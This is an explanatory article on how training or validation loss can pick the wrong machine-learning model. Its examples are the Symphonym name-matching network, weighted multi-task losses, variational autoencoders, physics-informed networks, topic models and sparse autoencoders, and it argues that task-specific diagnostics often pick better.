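# When Training or Validation Loss Picks the Wrong Model, and When Task-Specific Diagnostics Should Decide

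## How one loss number comes to choose a model

Model selection means choosing one machine-learning model from several candidates. The candidates may be copies of a single model saved at different points in training, versions with different settings, or models with different designs. Developers usually choose the candidate with the lowest loss, a number that measures a model's errors and that training is designed to reduce. This is reasonable and often identifies the best model, but it can also lead them to choose the one that does worst at the intended task.

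A small, clear example is the neural network in *Symphonym* (Gadd, 2026), which recognises a place name across writing systems, so that a search for London also finds Лондон. The network turns each name into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, and names that sound alike should get embeddings that are close together. Training has three phases, each with its own loss. First, a "teacher" network learns from phonetic transcriptions. A "student" network then learns to reproduce the teacher's embeddings from spelling alone. Finally, the student trains on hard cases, which are names that look alike but belong to different places.

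Gadd trained four candidate models, A, B, G and M, for the system's second generation and fixed the rule for choosing among them before any had finished training. M ended with the best validation loss in all three phases (0.0051, 0.0467 and 0.0206), but Gadd calls it the worst of the four in deployment.

| Measure | A | B | G | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True matches that pass the retrieval threshold (%) | 95.2 | 95.5 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
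| Separability of true from false matches (closer to zero is better) | −0.0574 | −0.0510 | −0.0593 | −0.0758 |
| Scrambled names that wrongly pass (%) | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Hard historical names, share with the right answer ranked first | 0.5179 | 0.4995 | 0.5081 | 0.5081 |
| Latin-script pairs, share with the right answer ranked first | 0.8495 | 0.8370 | 0.8464 | 0.8370 |

M was worst on only some measures. It came last on the two at the top of the table and tied for last on Latin-script pairs, but it ranked in the middle on hard historical names and was the best of the four at rejecting scrambled ones. The margins are also small. A's recall was one percentage point higher than M's, which is about forty name pairs in four thousand. Gadd chose A because it held larger leads elsewhere, although B beat it on both measures named in the rule (by roughly twelve pairs in four thousand on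 recall). Even so, a developer going by loss would have picked M, which loss favoured in all three phases, and deployed the candidate that finds the fewest true matches.

### What the numbers measure

*Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to split data. Developers fit the model on a training set, compare saved copies of it on a validation set they did not use for fitting, and measure the chosen copy on a test set they used for neither step. They trust validation loss, the loss on the validation set, more than training loss because a model can lower its training loss by memorising examples.

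A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model. A recipe is everything used to produce the model: its architecture (how the network is laid out), its data, its objective (the loss it trains on) and settings such as the batch size (the number of examples the network processes before each adjustment).

Language models and most classifiers train on log loss, also called cross-entropy. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually occurred:

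L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gives the next four tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39, and the average of these, the log loss, is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here 4, the same as if the model had split its probability equally among four tokens each time, one of them correct. On the same text and tokens, log loss and perplexity always rank models identically.

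Per-token losses aren't comparable when two models split the text into different tokens. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) therefore reports bits per byte, which is the total base-2 log loss divided by the length of the raw text in bytes. The four tokens above have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, for a total of 8. If they spell out 16 bytes of text, the model scores 0.5 bits per byte, and the same total loss would give the same score for any number of tokens.

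Symphonym's losses are of another kind. In the teacher's phase and again in the last phase, the network sees an anchor name, a second name for the same place (the positive) and a name for some other place (the negative). With d for the distance between two embeddings, the loss on that triplet is

max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + 0.3)

and it reaches zero once the negative lies at least 0.3 further from the anchor than the positive does. The middle phase adds two measures of how far the student's embedding is from the teacher's.

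None of these formulas measures whether a system can find Лондон in an index of tens of millions of names. When developers use a loss to predict that kind of success, it serves as a proxy metric, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters because it is easier to measure or available sooner. A diagnostic tests one specific property that the model is meant to have. For example, Gadd took 319 names and measured how often their anagrams passed the system's retrieval threshold. In the first generation, 70.5% of anagrams passed, compared with 83.7% of genuine spelling variants. Training had deliberately corrupted spellings so that "Lodnon" would still match London, but it had included no examples of reordered letters that should not match. None of the evaluations first published with the system would have revealed this problem. After Gadd added scrambled names as negatives, 5.0% of anagrams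 and 85.0% of genuine variants passed.

### Why developers reach for loss first

Developers choose models by loss partly because they already train on it. Training adjusts a network by following the slope of its loss, and accuracy has no usable slope because it stays flat while the model's probabilities shift, then jumps when one answer overtakes another. So developers train on a smooth loss as a surrogate for accuracy, as Apicella and colleagues explain, and computing that loss on held-out data as well takes little extra work. It requires only one pass through the text, with no answers to generate or grade. Task evaluations at the frontier can require human experts or running code, as Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, and on hard reasoning tasks small models and early checkpoints may all score too similarly to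 be ranked.

Log loss can change even when accuracy doesn't. If a model raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.001 to 0.01, it will almost certainly still answer incorrectly and its accuracy on that item will stay at zero, but its log loss on the item falls from 6.9 to 4.6. Every example contributes to log loss in this way, including the ones the model gets wrong.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how the signal-to-noise ratio of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) changes when it is scored by bits per byte on the correct answers. The signal is the spread of scores across different models, and the noise is the variation in one model's score over its last few checkpoints. For example, a one-billion-parameter model's score on a science benchmark varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points during its final 30 checkpoints. Switching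 to bits per byte raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems.

A cleaner signal also led to better decisions. Heineman and colleagues took 25 collections of training text and measured how often models of 150 million parameters ranked a pair of collections in the same order as models of a billion parameters did. On the competition problems of Minerva MATH, the small models' exact-match scores matched the large models' ranking 51% of the time, about what chance would give, while their bits per byte matched it 90% of the time. Agreement improved on nine in ten benchmarks, though on a few it barely changed or fell slightly.

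These figures support using loss on the correct answers to the task of interest, whereas developers who quote validation loss usually mean loss on general text. The advantage also shrinks with scale. *DataDecide* (2025) likewise found simple likelihood measures at least as good as accuracy for choosing data with small models, but accuracy tended to overtake them as the small models approached the size of the target model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, accordingly uses bits per byte on reference answers for small experiments and ordinary benchmark scores for larger ones.

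The ease of computing loss matters more now that AI agents run the experiments. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that the researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent alter the training code of a small language model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by about a tenth. Such a loop needs a single number that a program can read after each run. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), which adapts Karpathy's code, that number is validation bits per byte, and the baseline agent keeps a change only if it improves the number, without a person looking at the model between runs.

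### Stopping, tuning and comparing recipes

Developers use loss for three different decisions, and evidence that it works for one of them says little about the others.

One decision is when to stop a training run. Under a common method called patience, training ends when the validation metric has not improved for a set number of epochs (passes through the training data), and the developer keeps the best checkpoint so far. Apicella and colleagues studied the decision to stop separately from the choice of checkpoint. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a larger network on two image collections, ran all training to full length, and then worked out which checkpoint each criterion would have chosen with and without early stopping. For each choice, they measured how far its test score fell short of the best checkpoint in the whole run. They reported the 95th percentile of that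 shortfall, so the figures describe the bad cases.

One comparison on the tabular data used networks trained with cross-entropy and judged by macro-F1, a classification score that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Choosing the checkpoint from the full run by validation cross-entropy gave a shortfall of 31.2%, and choosing it by macro-F1 gave 17.1%. When the same criterion also decided when to stop, with a patience of 20 epochs, the order reversed, with shortfalls of 33.5% for cross-entropy and 43.4% for macro-F1. A likely reason is that macro-F1 depends only on which answers are right or wrong, so it changes in steps, and the stopping rule counts a tie as a failure to improve. A plateau can therefore end the run early, whereas a slowly falling loss lets it continue. On the image data, macro-F1 remained far better than cross-entropy under both procedures. The experiments included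 no language models, so the percentages are unlikely to apply to them, but developers can probably still use one metric to decide when to stop and another to choose the checkpoint.

Loss works best for choosing a setting within one recipe, where the data, objective and evaluation stay fixed while the developer changes, say, the network's width. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a typical step. A team of AI agents widened a small language model, increasing it from 50 million to 94 million parameters, and corrected the learning rate. Validation bits per byte fell by 0.00359, to 0.98214, and the agents kept the change. They accepted about one experiment in ten. A task score would probably not have shown the difference on a model this small.

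The decision that went wrong with M was a comparison between different recipes. Gadd concludes that validation loss orders candidates only within a fixed batch size and objective, and is not reliable across recipes. The study bases this on that one comparison and does not test it separately, but the arithmetic of the triplet loss shows how such a failure can arise. Suppose a network places a positive at distance 0.4 from the anchor. The loss is zero against an easy negative at distance 0.9, but 0.2 against a harder one at 0.5, even though the network is the same. If two recipes draw their negatives differently, or weigh their errors differently, one may have a lower loss only because its task is easier.

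A fixed evaluation avoids that problem. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration* holds its validation text constant, and the task instruction printed in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) forbids the agent to change the evaluation code or the data. The agent may change the architecture, model size, batch size and optimiser (the rule that adjusts the network). Each attempt gets five minutes of training, and the only goal is the lowest validation bits per byte. The resulting numbers are comparable, but the instruction includes no test of whether the model with the lowest one is also the best at anything besides predicting that text.

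The evidence is mixed on whether loss predicts task performance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that task results followed a single curve against validation loss, regardless of model size or which of its methods for stretching limited data was used. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which compares architectures, argues that pretraining loss is informative about language modelling but may not identify the better starting point for reasoning. Ordinary benchmarks did not help much either, because reasoning scores stayed near chance even in models with 8 billion parameters. The paper instead proposes a purpose-built diagnostic that includes examples of the skill in training from the start and tests the model on new inputs. This makes differences between architectures measurable in models with under 100 million parameters.

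## When a sum of loss terms hides which aim was met

Many networks have more than one aim, and developers usually combine the aims into one loss by adding them up. The middle phase of Symphonym's training did this with its two measures of the distance between student and teacher. For two aims, a summed objective has the form

L = w₁ × L₁ + w₂ × L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses for the separate aims and w₁ and w₂ are weights that the developer chooses. The weights set an exchange rate: an extra unit of L₂ costs as much as w₂/w₁ extra units of L₁. A model can therefore get worse on one aim and still lower its total, as long as it gains enough on the other.

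### What the weights decide

Suppose a network removes background noise from recorded speech. L₁ measures the remaining noise, and L₂ measures damage to the voice, which the design limits to 0.10. Model A scores 0.20 for noise and 0.30 for damage, and model B scores 0.45 and 0.08. With both weights at 1, A has the lower total loss, 0.50 against 0.53, although its damage is three times the limit. If w₁ stays at 1, B has the lower total when 0.45 + 0.08w₂ < 0.20 + 0.30w₂, which requires w₂ to be above about 1.14.

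Raising w₂ to 1.2 ranks this pair correctly but doesn't enforce the limit on damage. A new model with a noise score of 0.25 and a damage score of 0.14 would break the limit and still beat B, with a total of 0.42 against 0.55. A weight of 25 would rank every model that breaks the limit below B, because damage above 0.10 would add more than 2.5 to the total, and B's total is 2.45. But the same weight would also put a model with scores of 0.90 and 0.05 ahead of B, at 2.15, though both are within the limit and B leaves half as much noise. Because a weight only sets how much damage can be traded for less noise, a developer who needs a limit has to check L₂ by itself, for instance by first rejecting every candidate whose L₂ is above 0.10.

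Totals computed with different weights can't be compared. A has a lower total than B both at equal weights (0.50 versus 0.53) and with w₂ at 0.5 (0.35 versus 0.49). But if one team reports A at equal weights and another reports B with w₂ at 0.5, B appears better, with 0.49 to A's 0.50.

The units of each loss term act as hidden weights. A squared error in centimetres is 10,000 times the same error in metres, so changing the unit without changing the weights can reverse a ranking. Equal weights therefore aren't neutral. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained networks on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, to label each pixel and estimate its depth. They found that the labelling loss was about ten times as large as the depth loss, and that most of the best trade-offs on test images came from models trained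 with a labelling weight below 0.2.

### Trade-offs that no weights can select

The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one loss without doing worse on another. With positive weights, the candidate with the lowest weighted sum is always on the front. But some candidates on the front may never have the lowest sum, whatever the weights.

Suppose three models have losses of (0.10, 0.90), (0.90, 0.10) and (0.55, 0.55) on two aims. All three are on the Pareto front, and many developers would want the balanced one, but minimizing a weighted sum of the losses never selects it. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced model always totals 0.55. With equal weights the other two total 0.50 each, and with any other weights one of them totals less than 0.50.

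On a graph with one loss on each axis, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. The candidate with the lowest total is the last one this line touches as it slides towards the origin. A candidate in a dent in the front is never the last one touched, so *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) warns that trying many weights finds only the convex part of a front. When the losses themselves are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), the front has no dents, and every point on it can be reached with some choice of weights, as Xin and colleagues explain. That guarantee doesn't extend to choosing among five finished checkpoints, because they are only five separate points and the best compromise may lie in a dent.

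*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) explains where dents in the trade-off surface between task losses come from, using a two-layer linear network that learns several tasks. If the network has at least as many hidden units as tasks, it can reach the best possible loss on all of them at once, and minimizing the weighted sum with any positive weights leads to that solution. With fewer units, improving one task can make another worse. For k tasks and a single hidden unit, the attainable combinations of losses form 2^(k−1) curved surfaces. In an example with three tasks, the balanced solution lies in a valley where three surfaces meet, and minimizing a weighted sum cannot reach it, whatever the weights.

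In the theorem's setting, a weighted sum of losses can miss good compromises only when there are at least three tasks. With two tasks and one hidden unit, the attainable pairs of losses form an ellipse, and a suitable pair of weights selects any point on its Pareto front. Large nonlinear networks may behave differently, so the theorem shows that weighted sums can fail in this way but not how often they do.

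### Autoencoders that ignore their code

In a variational autoencoder, one of the two loss terms can rise while the other falls by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. The network has an encoder, which turns each data item x (an image, say) into a short code z, and a decoder, which is trained to rebuild x from z. For each item, the encoder produces a probability distribution over codes, e(z|x), and draws a code from it. Developers often build such a network to get the codes, which they can use to classify items or to search for new ones, such as molecules with a desired property.

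The loss is the sum of a distortion D and a rate R. The distortion is the decoder's log loss when it predicts the original item from its code. The rate is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between e(z|x), the encoder's distribution of codes for item x, and m(z), a reference distribution that is the same for every item. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. The rate can fall to zero if the encoder gives every item the same distribution of codes, but the code then carries no information about the item.

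*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) relates both terms to the mutual information I, which is how much the code reduces uncertainty about the item. I is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Let H be the entropy of the data, which is the uncertainty before seeing the code. The argument has three steps.

1. After someone sees the code, the remaining uncertainty is H − I. The decoder's log loss can't be lower than this, and it is higher by some amount a if the decoder's probabilities are off. So D = H − I + a.
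2. The rate equals I plus an amount b, the divergence between m(z) and the codes that the encoder actually produces across the whole dataset. So R = I + b.
3. Neither a nor b can be negative, which gives the bounds H − D ≤ I ≤ R.

Standard training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which is a lower limit on the log-probability that the model gives the data. It equals −(D + R), so the loss is

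D + R = H + a + b

and the mutual information has cancelled out. Each nat stored in the code adds one nat to the rate and takes one off the distortion. With ideal components, a model that stores nothing (R = 0, D = H) gets exactly the same loss as a model that stores everything (R = H, D = 0).

Real networks often end up with an empty code. A powerful decoder, such as one that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, can make the term a small without using the code. An empty code is also easy to match with m(z), which makes the term b small. Researchers call this outcome posterior collapse.

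Alemi and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data where they knew the right answer. A hidden variable took one of two values, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and produced a noisy number that they sorted into 30 bins. The observed number carried 0.5 nats of information about the hidden variable. They trained the same flexible model in two ways, and both versions reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly. Standard training gave a rate of 0.0002 nats, so the code held almost no information about the data. The other version minimised distortion while a penalty held the rate near 0.5. It reached a rate of 0.4999 nats, and its codes formed two clusters of about the right sizes. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results. The target of 0.5 came from knowing how the data were generated, and developers working with real data would have to guess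 it.

The same thing happened with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The table shows four runs of one architecture, which differ in β, the weight on the rate during training. The totals use a weight of 1 for every run, because the training losses aren't comparable across values of β.

| β | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | Total | What the decoder produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Good new digits, but unrelated to the input: an 8 came back as a 3 |
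| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | The right digit with a similar stroke width, other details varying |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | The right digit in the right style |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Almost perfect copies, but very poor new digits |

The top two runs differ by only 0.3 nats in total, but one ignores its input, while the other has learned the compact code the researchers wanted, which records the digit's identity. The run with the better code also has the slightly lower loss. But across all 209 runs on MNIST, the lowest total, 80.2 nats, came from a model with a rate of zero, so a developer who chose purely by loss would have picked an autoencoder with a code that carries no information about its input. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, 14 models had totals below 91.2 nats, with rates from 0.0074 to 10.92.

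An empty code is a fault only if someone needs to use the code. The run at the top of the table is still good for generating new digits, and its loss reflects that. Alemi and colleagues recommend reporting rate and distortion separately, which requires no extra computation because training already produces both.

Reporting the loss terms separately would have revealed the empty codes, but it still leaves a lot out. In *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2021) fed each reconstruction back into the encoder and penalised the distance between the old and new codes. They compared this with several existing methods on Omniglot, using 32-dimensional codes. They counted a dimension as active if its average value varied noticeably from one input to another.

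| Model | Total loss | Rate | Distortion | Mutual information | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training for the encoder | 88.84 | 2.38 | 86.46 | 2.28 | 6 |
| Neighbour embedding, squared error | 89.57 | 2.55 | 87.02 | 2.39 | 26 |
| Neighbour embedding, log probability | 89.61 | 3.40 | 86.21 | 0.81 | 28 |

The top two models have similar values in every column except the last, where one spreads its information over 26 dimensions and the other uses six. This difference seems to matter in practice. Tu and colleagues froze each decoder and searched for codes that would reproduce 50 given images. The search took about 16,200 steps with the squared-error version, compared with 26,900 with an ordinary variational autoencoder and 35,900 with a model whose encoder had extra training. This was a toy task, and they trained every model from the same random seed, so the exact figures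 may not be reliable. The count of active dimensions is also unreliable by itself, because the model in the bottom row has the most active dimensions of the three and by far the least information in them.

The choice of reconstruction loss also affects how a model organises its code. Image autoencoders now often add a neural loss, which compares images by the features another network detects in them. In *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026) trained models to the same rate with different mixtures of pixel error and neural loss. With mostly pixel error, a few dimensions of the code were precise and the rest were uncertain, whereas a larger share of neural loss spread the uncertainty more evenly. The effect was strong at rates of 60 nats and above but small at 20, where the codes held little information to distribute. Two models can therefore have the same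 rate but differently organised codes, and their distortions aren't comparable because they are measured with different mixtures of losses. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for readable features inside language models, also have a reconstruction term in their loss and leave open a similar question about how their codes are organised.

### Low loss and wrong physics

Physics-informed neural networks are a more complicated case. They learn to solve a differential equation without seeing the solution. The network takes a position x and time t and outputs a value u, such as a temperature. Its loss is the sum of three terms, which measure how badly u violates the equation at a set of sample points, how far u is from the known starting state, and how badly u violates the conditions at the edges.

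A standard test is the convection equation, ∂u/∂t + c × ∂u/∂x = 0, which describes a shape moving at speed c. If the shape starts as the wave sin x, the solution is sin(x − ct). A network that outputs zero everywhere satisfies the equation and the edge conditions exactly and misses only the starting wave, so its loss is 0.5 with all weights at 1. With the same weights and a speed of 30, a network that outputs a motionless wave has a loss of 450, because it matches the start exactly but violates the equation. Both outputs are useless as solutions, even though their total losses differ by a factor of 900.

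Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues found in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (2021) that ordinary training worked only at low wave speeds. The relative error was 75% at a speed of 20, 90% at 30 and 96% at 40. When they trained the same network on slow waves first and raised the speed gradually, the errors fell to 1%, 2% and 5%. Changing the weight on the equation term altered the error but didn't fix the problem.

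Krishnapriyan and colleagues report, however, that at high speeds training got stuck at a very high loss. Anyone watching the loss would have known that something was wrong, so these failures are not examples of a good loss hiding a bad solution.

Later work did find wrong solutions with low losses. *FP64 is All You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a plain network on four equations, first in the usual single precision and then in double precision, which keeps about twice as many digits.

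| Equation | Loss, single precision | Error | Loss, double precision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection (speed 50) | 0.0133 | 69% | 0.000005 | 0.6% |
| Wave | 0.0174 | 27% | 0.000042 | 0.8% |
| Reaction | 0.1991 | 98% | 0.00001 | 2.7% |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.4703 | 97% | 0.000013 | 1.6% |

On the convection and wave equations, the single-precision loss was low enough that a developer could easily have mistaken it for a sign of success. The other two losses were not low. Xu and colleagues trace the failures to the optimiser, which stops once its steps produce changes smaller than 0.0000001. Single precision can't represent changes that small in numbers near 1, so training ended early. When they continued training a failed convection network in double precision, the loss fell slightly further and the error dropped steeply.

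The loss ranked the networks correctly here, since the right solution had the lower loss on every equation, but reading a loss of 0.0133 as close enough to zero would have been a mistake. No single threshold would have helped, because the wave network had a higher loss than the convection network but well under half its error. The ranking was also less reliable among poor solutions. On convection, a different type of network called a KAN had nearly twice the plain network's loss but a slightly smaller error (62%), although the two errors overlap once the variation between runs is included.

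The physics-informed network example is weaker evidence against summed losses than the autoencoders are. The published losses are totals, so we can't tell which term was at fault, and continuing to minimise the same sum fixed the problem. The example does support checking a physics-informed network against a case with a known solution before trusting a small loss.

### Why sums work better for training than for selection

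Training on a weighted sum of losses has worked well. The alternatives include specialised multi-task optimisers, most of which compute a separate gradient for each task (the direction in which to adjust the network) and alter these gradients when the tasks conflict. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of them with a plain sum, in which every weight is 1, on overlapping digits, 40 attributes of faces, street scenes and simulated robot tasks. Once training included standard safeguards against overfitting and instability, no specialised method consistently beat the sum. The sum was also much faster. On the faces, one specialised method took about 35 times as long per pass through the data. On 50 robot tasks, a run with the sum took roughly 15 hours, while three of the specialised methods took more than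 a week.

Xin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by tuning the weights. They trained small translation models from English into French and Chinese, trying nine mixtures of the two languages and six learning rates. Every specialised method they tested landed on the Pareto front traced by the weighted sums, so a sum with the right weights could match any of them. *AutoScale* (2025) calls finding those weights a major open challenge, because even the more efficient searches need several training runs.

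These results seem to conflict with the dents that Hu and colleagues describe, and with their experiments on a real dataset, which found balanced solutions that weighted sums missed. The two findings may be compatible, because the translation tests used two tasks at a time, and in the linear model dents appear only with three or more. For most developers, a tuned sum is probably still the sensible way to begin training, since it takes much less compute.

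None of this makes the sum a good way to choose between finished models. During training, the sum is used to push the network towards some good trade-off. If the trade-off turns out badly, the developer can train again with different weights and keep all the results as candidates. The final choice determines which trade-off users get, and the training weights may be unrelated to what users need. A low labelling weight worked well on Cityscapes because the labelling loss was so large, so the weight doesn't show whether labels matter less than depth for driving.

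For the translation models, the ranking of the specialised methods depended on how the two languages were weighted. When Xin and colleagues scored the methods with a weight of 0.9 on French and 0.1 on Chinese, MGDA beat GradNorm and PCGrad. With equal weights, the same GradNorm and PCGrad models beat MGDA. The team did use an average of the two languages' validation losses to pick the checkpoint within each run. This made little difference for French and Chinese, because the last checkpoint was often the best.

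Kurin and colleagues trained on summed losses but selected checkpoints by task measures. For digits and faces, they kept the checkpoint with the highest average validation accuracy. They couldn't average the measures on Cityscapes, because those for labels and depth have no common scale, so they chose the best checkpoint for each measure separately. This was fair for comparing training methods, but using those checkpoints can mean running several networks instead of one. A developer who can deploy only one still has to decide how much labelling accuracy to give up for a better depth estimate.

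## Topic models and sparse autoencoders: when the aim is features people can understand

People train some models mainly to study the features those models learn. A historian may want to know which themes appear in a newspaper archive, and a safety researcher may want to know which concepts a language model is using. Nobody has a list of the correct themes or concepts to train on, so developers train these models to predict or reconstruct data and hope the features will make sense.

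### Word intrusion and topic intrusion

A topic model learns topics from a collection of documents. Each topic is a probability distribution over words, and each document is a mixture of topics. Researchers usually compare topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to the words in unseen documents. Log loss is the negative average logarithm of that probability. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether models with higher held-out likelihood also have topics that make more sense to people.

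In the word-intrusion test, a person sees six words in random order and tries to pick the intruder. Five are the most probable words in one topic, and the intruder is improbable in that topic but probable in another. Most people shown dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow will pick apple, but if the topic's own words don't belong together, they can only guess. The score is the share of people who find the intruder. One topic learned from newspaper articles had the top words committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis, and seven out of eight people wrongly chose taxis as the intruder.

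The topic-intrusion test checks whether a model matches topics to documents sensibly. A person reads a document's title and first few sentences and sees four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the topics to which the model assigns the highest probability for that document. The fourth has a low probability, and the person has to identify it.

Chang and colleagues tested three kinds of topic model. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) fits each document's mixture of topics separately. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes that topics occur almost independently of each other, while the correlated topic model (CTM) learns which topics tend to occur together. The researchers trained each kind with 50, 100 and 150 topics on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, holding out a fifth of the documents. Eight paid online workers completed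 each task. The table gives the log loss per held-out word.

| Collection | Topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 50 | 7.321 | 7.334 | 7.338 |
| *New York Times* | 100 | 7.276 | 7.265 | 7.283 |
| *New York Times* | 150 | 7.248 | 7.247 | 7.238 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | 7.526 | 7.533 | 7.538 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | 7.463 | 7.439 | 7.475 |
| Wikipedia | 150 | 7.427 | 7.387 | 7.436 |

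CTM had the lowest loss in three of the six comparisons. Its largest lead over LDA, on Wikipedia with 150 topics, corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,615 against LDA's 1,680. CTM also did best in five of the six on a second predictive measure, the average rank a model gave to the words that occurred. But it did worst on word intrusion, where LDA did best in most cases.

Loss also fell for every model on both collections as the number of topics rose from 50 to 150, so a developer choosing by loss would always have picked 150. But people found pLSI's topics harder to understand as their number grew. Overall, Chang and colleagues found that models with higher likelihood tended to have less interpretable topics. They suggest that very fine-grained topics are less useful to people.

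The word-intrusion test may partly explain CTM's poor result, as Chang and colleagues suggest. The intruder comes from another topic, which may be closely related in a model that learns correlated topics. People could then miss the intruder even if both topics make sense. This problem might also affect models with many topics, since more of their topics are likely to be similar.

### Sparse autoencoders and feature absorption

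A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this list has 2,304 entries at each layer. Individual entries are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder converts the list into a much longer one, often with 16,000 or 65,000 entries, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Researchers call these entries latents and hope that each will correspond to one concept.

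The encoder computes each latent as a weighted sum of the activations and replaces negative results with zero. Each latent also has a direction in the space of activations. The decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its latent and adds up the results (plus a constant) to rebuild the original list. With x for the activations, x̂ for the reconstruction and h for the latents, the standard loss is

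L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation of the latents, and λ sets its weight, so this is another summed objective. The directions have a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the latents smaller and the directions longer. Some designs have no such penalty. TopK, for example, keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero.

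Neither term measures whether a latent corresponds to a concept. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of an autoencoder that has unlimited latents but uses only one at a time. In theory it could reconstruct everything perfectly, but it would reveal nothing about how the language model represents concepts.

Feature absorption is a more realistic failure. Suppose a language model represents "mammal" and "pig" as orthogonal unit vectors m and p. Horses and pigs are both mammals, so the activations are m for "horse" and m + p for "pig". An autoencoder with two latents can reconstruct both activations perfectly in two ways.

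| | Separate features | Absorbed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of the two latents | m and p | m and (m + p)/√2 |
| Values for "horse" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Values for "pig" | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Total activation for "pig" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The combined direction has to be divided by √2 to have length 1, so its latent must equal √2 to rebuild m + p. An ordinary encoder can produce these values. For the first latent, the dot product of the activations with m − p is 1 for "horse" and 0 for "pig". For the second, the dot product with √2 × p is 0 for "horse" and √2 for "pig".

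The absorbed version therefore has a lower loss for any positive λ. The reduction can be small, but no other term in the loss offsets it. If one mammal in 20 is a pig, the average penalty falls from 1.05λ to about 1.02λ. TopK training also favors the absorbed version, because it uses one latent for "pig" instead of two. Absorption works only because one feature implies the other. If p sometimes occurred without m, the absorbed version would need a negative latent to reconstruct p alone, which the encoder can't produce.

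The result is a latent that seems to represent "mammal" but actually represents "mammal, except pig". Someone using it to detect mammals would miss every pig, and wouldn't discover the error by checking the examples it responds to. Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a latent for words starting with S might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%.

### SAEBench and the Matryoshka autoencoders

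Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test directly for properties like these. They trained more than 200 autoencoders with seven architectures, compared them mostly on Gemma-2-2B, and scored them on eight measures.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict when it will be active |
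| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents are enough to recognise a known concept, such as a profession |
| Feature absorption | Whether a concept's main latents miss cases that other latents cover |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact (Paris is now in Japan) but not a related one (Parisians speak French) |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects |
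| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class |

Loss recovered is the share of the language model's predictive ability that remains when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer. Suppose the model's log loss is normally 2.5, rises to 10.5 when those activations are all set to zero, and is 2.7 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction has recovered (10.5 − 2.7)/(10.5 − 2.5), or 97.5%. Developers of new architectures had mostly competed on this measure, or on squared error, at a given number of active latents.

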